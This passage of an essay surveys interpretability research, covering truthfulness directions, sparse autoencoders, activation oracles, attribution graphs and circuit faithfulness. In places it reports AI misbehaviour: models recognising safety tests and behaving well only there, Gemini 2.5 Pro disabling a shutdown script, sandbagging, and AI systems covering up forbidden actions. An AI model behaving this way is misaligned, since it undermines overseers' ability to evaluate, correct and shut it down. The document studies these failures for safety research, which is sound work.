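To find a model's representation of truthfulness, they show it statements that vary in truthfulness and ask how truthful each one is. They record the activations at the last token, subtract them in pairs, and find the main direction along which the differences lie. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. If h is the list of activations for a new statement and v is the direction, the statement's score is

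score = h·v

Suppose each list has two numbers. A true statement about France gives (3, 1) and a false one gives (1, 1), while a true statement about chess gives (3, 6) and a false one gives (1, 6). Subtracting false from true removes the topic and leaves (2, 0) in both cases. The vector v, which has length 1, is therefore (1, 0). A new statement with activations (2.8, 9) scores 2.8 along v, close to the true statements' score of 3. To make the model more truthful, the researchers can add a multiple of v to its activations as it runs.

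Zou and colleagues tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat chose the right answer 30% of the time under the standard method, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score raised this to between 66% and 70%. Asking the model to describe in words how truthful each answer was gave 59%, so most of the improvement came from asking a better question. In the 13-billion-parameter version, asking in words did about as well as using the scores.

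Zou and colleagues also changed models' behaviour by altering their activations, which in one test raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the scores because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But the method is limited as a way to predict behaviour. Researchers have to run the model on a prompt before they can score it, and they have to choose the concept in advance, so they will miss behaviours nobody thought to look for.

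Representation engineering is also open to the objection about unusual cases. A direction in the larger LLaMA model is a list of 8,192 numbers, while the model has 70 billion weights. A reader made a similar objection to *Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post expressing the hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. The reader wrote that if a one-sentence rhyme can get round a model's safety training, a single number averaged over millions of parameters will miss it.

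The two camps may be closer than they sound. A direction that represents truthfulness is a feature in the field's usual sense, and Sharkey and colleagues, writing for the mechanistic side, accept that networks do not naturally divide into architectural components such as neurons and heads. In a comment on Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, a reader described a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. The reader reported that removing any one of 13 of its 15 new features barely changed its predictions. When the reader's team grouped features that were active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. A comment is weak evidence, but this one describes a population-level result that came from sparse autoencoders.

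### What would count as emergence

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe emergent properties as ones that appear spontaneously once a system is complex enough. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a higher standard. A sudden jump in test scores does not qualify by itself. There must also be coarse variables that predict the system's behaviour and "screen off" the details, meaning that anyone who knows the coarse variables gains nothing by learning the rest:

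P(future | coarse variables, details) = P(future | coarse variables)

Fluid dynamics comes close to this, since engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from bulk properties without knowing where any molecule is. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a case of emergence:

- The system becomes organised in a new way as it gains components.
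- It changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
- It uses compressed internal representations.
- It develops new building blocks for encoding regularities.
- Abilities it gained on one task help it with different ones.

Economics is one of their examples. They write that nobody needs to track every individual to predict a recession, because stock prices, unemployment and interest rates support effective, if imperfect, theories. These theories are weaker than "imperfect" suggests, since forecasters missed the 2008 recession, but the model built up from households missed it too.

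Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In a gas or a crystal, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, which they call "knowledge-out". Economies, brains and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every weight individually, so large-scale order does not arise automatically as it does in a crystal. In the extreme case, a model might copy the structure of its training data piece by piece, and there would be no coarse description to find.

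OthelloGPT is one of Krakauer and colleagues' better candidates for emergence. Researchers trained this transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because another study suggested that the representation was a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the model uses it. Zou and colleagues read the same work more favourably, because the original researchers changed the model's behaviour by editing its activations.

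Either way, watching the model play could not have settled the matter. Krakauer and colleagues say that in knowledge-in systems, outward behaviour cannot establish emergence and researchers have to look "under the hood". Someone who wants to ignore the neurons must first show that, given a coarser description, details about them don't improve predictions of what the network will do, and showing this takes interpretability research.

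### Patterns of connection

Some researchers would still study components, but focus on how they relate to one another. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous 2026 paper, argues that many important phenomena in transformers are relational and proposes borrowing methods from network neuroscience, which treats the brain as a graph of connected regions. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to refuse certain requests, then finds that they can undo this by changing the paths between attention heads but not by changing the MLPs. On this view, the fine-tuning changed the model's connectivity, which a list of what each component does might not reveal.

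Patterns are easy to find in a large graph, so the paper calls for comparisons with chance. For example, a network has a "rich club" if its best-connected components are unusually well connected to one another. Suppose these components have 60% of the possible links among themselves, and the average is 55% in random networks where each component keeps the same number of links. The ratio is then only 1.09, and most of the apparent club is explained by those components having many links. The paper also calls for researchers to state what counts as a component and a link, which prompts they used, and what behaviour the pattern should predict. It sets out eight hypotheses, each with a result that would count against it, but reports no experiments on transformers. It notes that how the graph is built can change the answer.

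Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. In passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they measured how strongly each pair of entries in a layer's output rose and fell together. (They call these entries neurons, which is a broader use of the word.) From these correlations, they estimated how well the model had predicted each passage. In three small models, the correlations accounted for 85% to 91% of the variation in how well the model predicted passages held back for testing, while the activations themselves accounted for only 39% to 43%. The strongest 1% of correlations alone still accounted for more than 60%.

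The comparison favours the correlations somewhat, because a layer with 768 entries has about 295,000 pairwise correlations, which give the estimator far more data. Still, the correlations do seem to contain information that the activations, as Zheng and colleagues used them, do not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used matched controls and found that connectivity within groups of attention heads fell in all 16 comparisons when models underperformed on purpose. In both studies, the researchers had to run the model on the text before measuring any connections, so neither study tested whether such patterns can predict behaviour on prompts that nobody has run.

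## The view that partial understanding at several levels is enough

Some researchers think a network can be made safer without a complete account of it at any level. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now pick problems that matter for safety and use whatever works, including methods that don't involve looking inside the model. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change.

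### A safety test that stopped working

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two from its activations while it ran, and misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%.

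The researchers needed only a single pair of prompts, and they understood very little about what else was happening in the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The direction may also have contained something that makes a model misbehave, in which case the 8% would be weak evidence about the unaltered model. Google DeepMind's team doubts this but thinks it needs checking.

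The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Interpretability research has succeeded with the legible structure but made little progress on the rest. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct a model's activations with large errors, and when researchers ablate one component, others often compensate. Models now also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a program picks each token partly at random. A circuit for such an answer would have to include chance events, such as the model writing "wait" earlier in its reasoning.

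### A linear probe against sparse autoencoders

The team had already been disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had expected a detector built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than one fitted to all the activations, because a detector with fewer inputs would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of this idea, using detectors meant to identify harmful user requests to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

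The detectors' training set contained 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful in new ways.

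The baseline, a linear probe, scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the chance of rating a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector that used one sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features worked well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, which means misranking four or five pairs in every hundred instead of about one in a thousand.

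Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers fixed this flaw before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting hypotheses nobody had considered, but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

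The result counts against extending Lucas's argument to networks. Lucas expected relations fitted to totals to break down in new conditions, and relations built on underlying factors to last. In this test, the crude fit held up better when conditions changed. But this was only one task, and someone like Cammarata could say that sparse autoencoder features were never the network's real parts.

### Anthropic's change of plan

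Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of networks, by splitting them into components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants better monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, and Anthropic's researchers already use tools that turn activations into text in their pre-release audits of models.

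One reason for the change is that models increasingly work things out without writing their reasoning down, so developers learn less from the reasoning they do write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

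The team also wants to describe models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. This seems useful because the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision, and a list of the thousands of neurons active at that moment would explain neither well.

### How activations become text

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a question for the oracle, put some placeholder tokens in front of it, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own residual stream at those positions:

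h′ = h + |h| · (v / |v|)

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the activation from the model under study, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. The oracle learns from about a million examples of answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, or predicting nearby words.

Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On models that follow secret coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

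A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer turns an activation h into English text, and a reconstructor computes an estimate ĥ from that text alone. Training minimizes |h − ĥ|², so the text has to contain information about h. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

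The Jacobian lens gives single words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers average these tables for one layer of a model over many positions in many texts, which gives them a fixed linear formula for reading words from any new activation at that layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the results as concepts the model is poised to put into words.

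### Are the readings true?

Nobody has ground truth for what an activation means, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good, and linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

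The tool could also be working out what text the model was reading and answering from that, in which case a person could just read the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. Natural language autoencoders seem especially prone to it because both halves start by training on summaries of the preceding text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains.

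Researchers have used models with secrets to check whether a verbalizer's readings contain information from inside the model or only from the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes giving the same text to three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to have a different secret word. The verbalizer gave a different answer for each version, and those differences could not have come from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping versions and recovered the secret word for most of them. So the readings do contain information from inside the model, at least when researchers have put a secret there.

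The descriptions also contain invented claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced these by rewarding claims that a judge could verify, but doing this for too long made the descriptions vague. On some tests, including one for the reasoning behind answers to maths problems, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improved. This is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles often answer when their confidence is low, and one evaluation found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check.

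As evidence for the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can say what the lens shows when asked what it is thinking about, and can change what the lens shows on request. But some of the words the lens shows are spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the problem to positions in the text that add noise to the average, and get more reliable readings mainly by discarding those positions.

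In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Text tools need similar checks, because a language model can write a fluent description of almost anything. For now, it seems safest to treat these descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit.

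### Warning signs and causes

Supporters of this view aim for much less than predicting everything a model might do. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, and aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security flaw into important code, for example, investigators need evidence about whether it was scheming or confused on that occasion, but they do not have to prove anything about the rest of its behaviour. The team also wants linear probes that need little compute to monitor a running model for signs of deception or sabotage.

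An explanation of one failure can still support a forecast. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. If so, a prompt that clearly put shutdown first should solve the problem, and with that prompt the model always complied. The researchers had not needed to look at a single activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover other models.)

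Tools that read activations have not yet made forecasts like this easier. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study that tested whether such tools help predict how changing the prompt will affect a model's behaviour. Several of them, including natural language autoencoders, added nothing to what researchers could predict from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If so, these tools could help explain a failure or catch one in progress but do little to predict the next one.

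Central banks also use different tools for different jobs, although Google DeepMind's team does not make this comparison. Edge and Gürkaynak found that the Federal Reserve's Greenbook was a better guide to current inflation than a DSGE model, but DSGE models are meant for questions about new policies, which are harder to judge from experience. Neither has to be a complete account of the economy to be useful. But using several methods does not guarantee that one of them will reveal a problem, as forecasters found in 2008.

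### Dangers nobody looked for

The same thing could happen with AI models. Anthropic's researchers corrected the tests of Sonnet 4.5 because they suspected that the model recognised the tests. If it had also behaved well for another reason that nobody suspected, they would not have corrected for it, and the 8% figure would have been too low. Partial tools cannot establish that a model is safe, because they miss whatever nobody thought to check. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that a verbalizer can invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect. It urges researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric.

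One reader commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the problem and that everyone seems to have given up. Another replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, which can greatly reduce the risk without solving the problem.

Google DeepMind's team says it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It does not rule out that others will succeed, but it does not think safety depends on it, and it avoids plans that require proof that a model is aligned. It adds that sparse autoencoders and similar tools sometimes reveal things nobody was looking for. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to cover the rest.

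How well this works depends on whether the techniques miss different things. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three are unable to detect the same 5% of harmful actions, at least 50 in a thousand get through. Adding different kinds of safeguard can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but nobody can calculate the remaining risk without knowing how many harmful actions they all miss.

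## Do explanations of the parts add up to the whole?

Suppose part of a network outputs the larger of two signals, A and B, and both happen to be 5. A researcher tests what each signal contributes by setting it to 0 and looking at the output. Removing either signal alone leaves the output at 5, so neither seems to matter, but removing both takes it to 0. If that part of the network outputs the smaller signal instead, removing either one takes the output to 0, so the separate effects add up to 10, twice the joint effect of 5.

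| Output (A = B = 5) | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Sum of separate effects | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B = 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Larger of A and B = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Smaller of A and B = 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Separate effects are guaranteed to add up only if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one part. (Gorman's condition for households is stricter, because it also requires everyone's response to have the same slope.) A transformer doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because what each component adds to the residual stream depends on what earlier components wrote there. Predictions about two components together may therefore be badly wrong, even if the effect of every component has been measured separately. Testing every combination is impractical, because 26 components can be switched off in about 67 million combinations.

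### A circuit for choosing a name

A well-known early circuit shows the problem in a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019). Given "When Anna and Tom sat down to dinner, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. Others use that information to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "Tom". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

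To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues used logits, the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities. In the full model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This kept what the sentences had in common, such as their grammar, but removed the information about which name was repeated. The gap fell to 3.10, so the circuit accounted for 87% of the original gap.

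The test left the MLPs running. As with the two signals, switching off any one MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of them left the model unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues realised that a high score was not enough. If a model had two identical circuits and needed only one of them, either would look like a full explanation by itself. They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they switched off the same heads K in the circuit C and in the whole model M. If F is the average gap between the two names, then

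|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K. It was small when they chose heads at random or removed a whole group, even though other heads can take over when the Name Mover Heads are off. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is nearly as large as the original gap.

The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, but it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. So a less complete explanation can get a better faithfulness score.

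The circuit still led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating both should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the other name instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The circuit predicted that errors would increase but not by how much, because that depends on how strongly the competing heads respond.

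### Different ways of switching off the rest

The 87% figure depends on seemingly minor choices about how to test the circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with different methods of ablation. They varied, for example, whether they replaced a head's output everywhere or only on particular connections to later components, and whether they replaced it with an average or with its value on a different prompt. Depending on such choices, the circuit could score above 100%, meaning it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong one.

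The score also depends on whether we average the gaps before calculating a percentage or calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Both have an average gap of 2.5, so the first method gives the circuit a score of 100%. The second method gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gives a substantially higher score for the real circuit.

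Scores also varied greatly from one prompt to the next when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit is therefore a reasonable guide to the model's average performance on the task, but a poor guide to many individual prompts. Economists' representative agents have a similar weakness, since one household can match total spending without resembling any real one. (Miller and colleagues do not make this comparison.)

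A better method may not reveal one true circuit, because whether a connection seems necessary can depend on how researchers test it. Miller and colleagues examined this using tiny transformers that other researchers had built directly from short programs, so their workings are known. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. If researchers replace the connection's value with one from another prompt, nothing changes and the connection seems unnecessary, but if they replace it with zero, the calculation breaks and the connection seems essential.

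Both tests are valid, but one covers only how the model does the task when it already knows the positions, while the other covers everything the model needs to do the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a single best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the method of ablation. A faithfulness score therefore predicts what the model will do when researchers switch off everything outside the circuit in that particular way, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

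### 45,543 explanations of six neurons

Even with a fixed method, many explanations can pass its tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1". They found 45,543 interpretations that matched what the neurons did, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

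Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of two candidate algorithms. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

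The large total exaggerates the disagreement, because two explanations count as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from random noise the researchers added), so there is little evidence to choose between explanations. A language model must use the same neurons for many tasks at once, which might rule out most of the alternatives. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, they found fewer explanations, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions.

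Making the networks larger had the opposite effect. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

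Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. All 45,543 explanations give the right output for each of the four inputs, so any of them can be used to predict familiar cases. But they describe different steps, so they may give different predictions about what will happen if someone edits a neuron, retrains the network or gives it an unusual input. Economists face a similar problem because of the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, though again this comparison is not in the paper. Many populations have the same total demand, so an economist who knows only the total cannot tell how a particular population would respond to a tax on some of its members.

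### Tracing one prompt through a replacement model

Newer methods trace a model's computation on a single prompt, so they avoid averaging over prompts that the model may handle differently. The best known is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that tries to reproduce what the MLPs do. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one:

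estimated output of MLP at layer L = sum of what active features from layers 1 to L add there

Replacing all the MLPs with these estimates gives a "replacement model" whose MLP computations run through features that people can try to interpret. The attention heads are unchanged.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the explained parts of an 18-layer model work when put together. Their best replacement model, which used 10 million features, picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They made the test fairly hard by choosing prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

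To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that its output on that prompt exactly matches the original model's. If an MLP adds 10 units to the stream in some direction and the active features account for 8, an "error node" supplies the other 2. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The outputs would match however bad the features were, because the error nodes make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

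The attribution graph shows how much each active feature, error node and input token contributes to later features and to the output. For example, on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B runs from Dallas to features for Texas, then to features that promote the word "Austin". It also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

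A better test is whether a graph predicts the effects of interfering with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a good guide to which effects would be large. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the differences grew over later layers, and the effects could end up very different in size.

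### When the graphs are informative

In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure reflects their own judgement of usefulness and doesn't measure accuracy. The published examples come mostly from the successes.

Some of the failures occur because the method fixes the attention patterns, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns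 to the graphs.

Other failures come from the error nodes, which affect later features but have no explanation themselves. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The features come from training on ordinary text, so they are likely to miss most where the model is doing something unusual. This is a problem for predicting rare failures, because prompts designed to get round a model's safety training often look strange.

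Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, reproduced many of the original findings in smaller open models. They describe the graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many graphs and work out what they have in common.

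That step can go wrong even if every graph is accurate. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The attribution graphs instead showed a collection of "lookup table" features, each for certain combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders break up the geometry because their training rewards them for preserving information but not its arrangement. A description of the helix might help predict what the model will do with larger numbers, but a list of lookup features may not, even if it reproduces every sum in the test set.

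### Small errors at many layers

Replacing a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually makes the model worse, even at a single layer. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

Researchers often report this kind of result as "loss recovered", which can make it look much better. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, an autoencoder raises it to 2.4, and wiping out the activations altogether raises it to 12. The autoencoder has recovered 96% of the loss:

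(12 − 2.4) ÷ (12 − 2.0) = 0.96

But a 0.4 increase in loss means the probability of the right token typically falls by a third. The score looks good mainly because wiping out the activations does so much damage. Models learn common patterns early in training, and most of the remaining computation goes into small improvements, so a modest rise in loss can undo a lot of learning.

A circuit usually spans several layers, so researchers need features at all of them, and the errors can build up. Suppose each layer's reconstruction introduces an error of up to ε, and each layer multiplies any error it receives by up to g. After n layers, the total error could be as large as

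ε × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

For 18 layers, this comes to less than 5ε if g is 0.8, 18ε if g is 1, and about 128ε if g is 1.2. These are worst cases, and errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. But autoencoder errors may be less likely to cancel, because they don't appear to be random. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a linear formula can predict much of an error from the original activations.

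Larger autoencoders help, but only up to a point. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the error of existing autoencoders falls as researchers add features but levels off above zero:

error = c + a × (number of features)^(−b)

If c is 0.1, for example, no number of features will bring the error below 0.1. This formula describes one way of training autoencoders, and a different method could reduce the error further.

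Cross-layer transcoders have a similar problem. The largest ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained had an average normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the Haiku transcoder had three times as many features. This suggests that more capable models are harder to reconstruct, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. Performance fell much less when Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons at every layer, but those neurons still had their exact activations. Replacing the activations with estimates based on descriptions brings the errors back.

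### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Sharkey and colleagues make the more basic objection that sparse autoencoders break down the wrong thing. A feature is a pattern in the activations, but the mechanisms that turn one set of activations into the next are in the weights. Someone with a list of the features before and after a layer still has to work out how the layer computes the later features from the earlier ones.

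Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. (Parameters include the weights and the constants that neurons add.) It splits each table of weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Suppose a layer takes two inputs, x and y, and computes two outputs:

3x + y and x + 3y

We can write this as the sum of two pieces. The first depends only on the total of the inputs and adds 2(x + y) to both outputs. The second depends only on their difference and adds x − y to the first output and y − x to the second. We can ignore the second piece when x and y are equal, and the first when y is −x, because the piece we ignore is then zero.

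The same table can be split in endless ways, so researchers look for a split where the model needs as few pieces as possible on any given input. They can test a proposed split by switching off random mixtures of the pieces that should be unnecessary for that input. This guards against the problem with the two equal signals, because it removes pieces together as well as separately.

Goodfire extended this approach to language models in 2026 with VPD, the method Linsefors cites as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. The pieces add up to the original weights, so there is no reconstruction error when all of them are switched on. That is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't by itself give a short explanation. To explain what happens on a prompt, someone has to leave out the pieces that seem not to matter, which can introduce errors, and then describe the rest.

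### Requiring explanations to compose

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose defining an explanation so that its parts must add up to the whole. They warn that if researchers divide a model in the wrong places, "even perfectly described parts will not add up to a complete explanation".

Their framework separates a model's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect, from what each part computes. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. An explanation assigns a description to each part, and the descriptions have to fit together in the same way as the parts. Each one must also be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part from it. If f is what a part computes and f* is the version rebuilt from its description, then

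distance between f and f* ≤ ε

for every part, where ε is the largest error the researcher will accept. Gauderis and colleagues call this compositional faithfulness. Among the explanations that meet it, they prefer the shortest.

This is a much higher standard than labelling neurons, because nobody could rebuild a neuron from the label "responds to the *Titanic*". The simulation test by Tigges and colleagues comes closer to this standard, but it covers only one neuron at a time.

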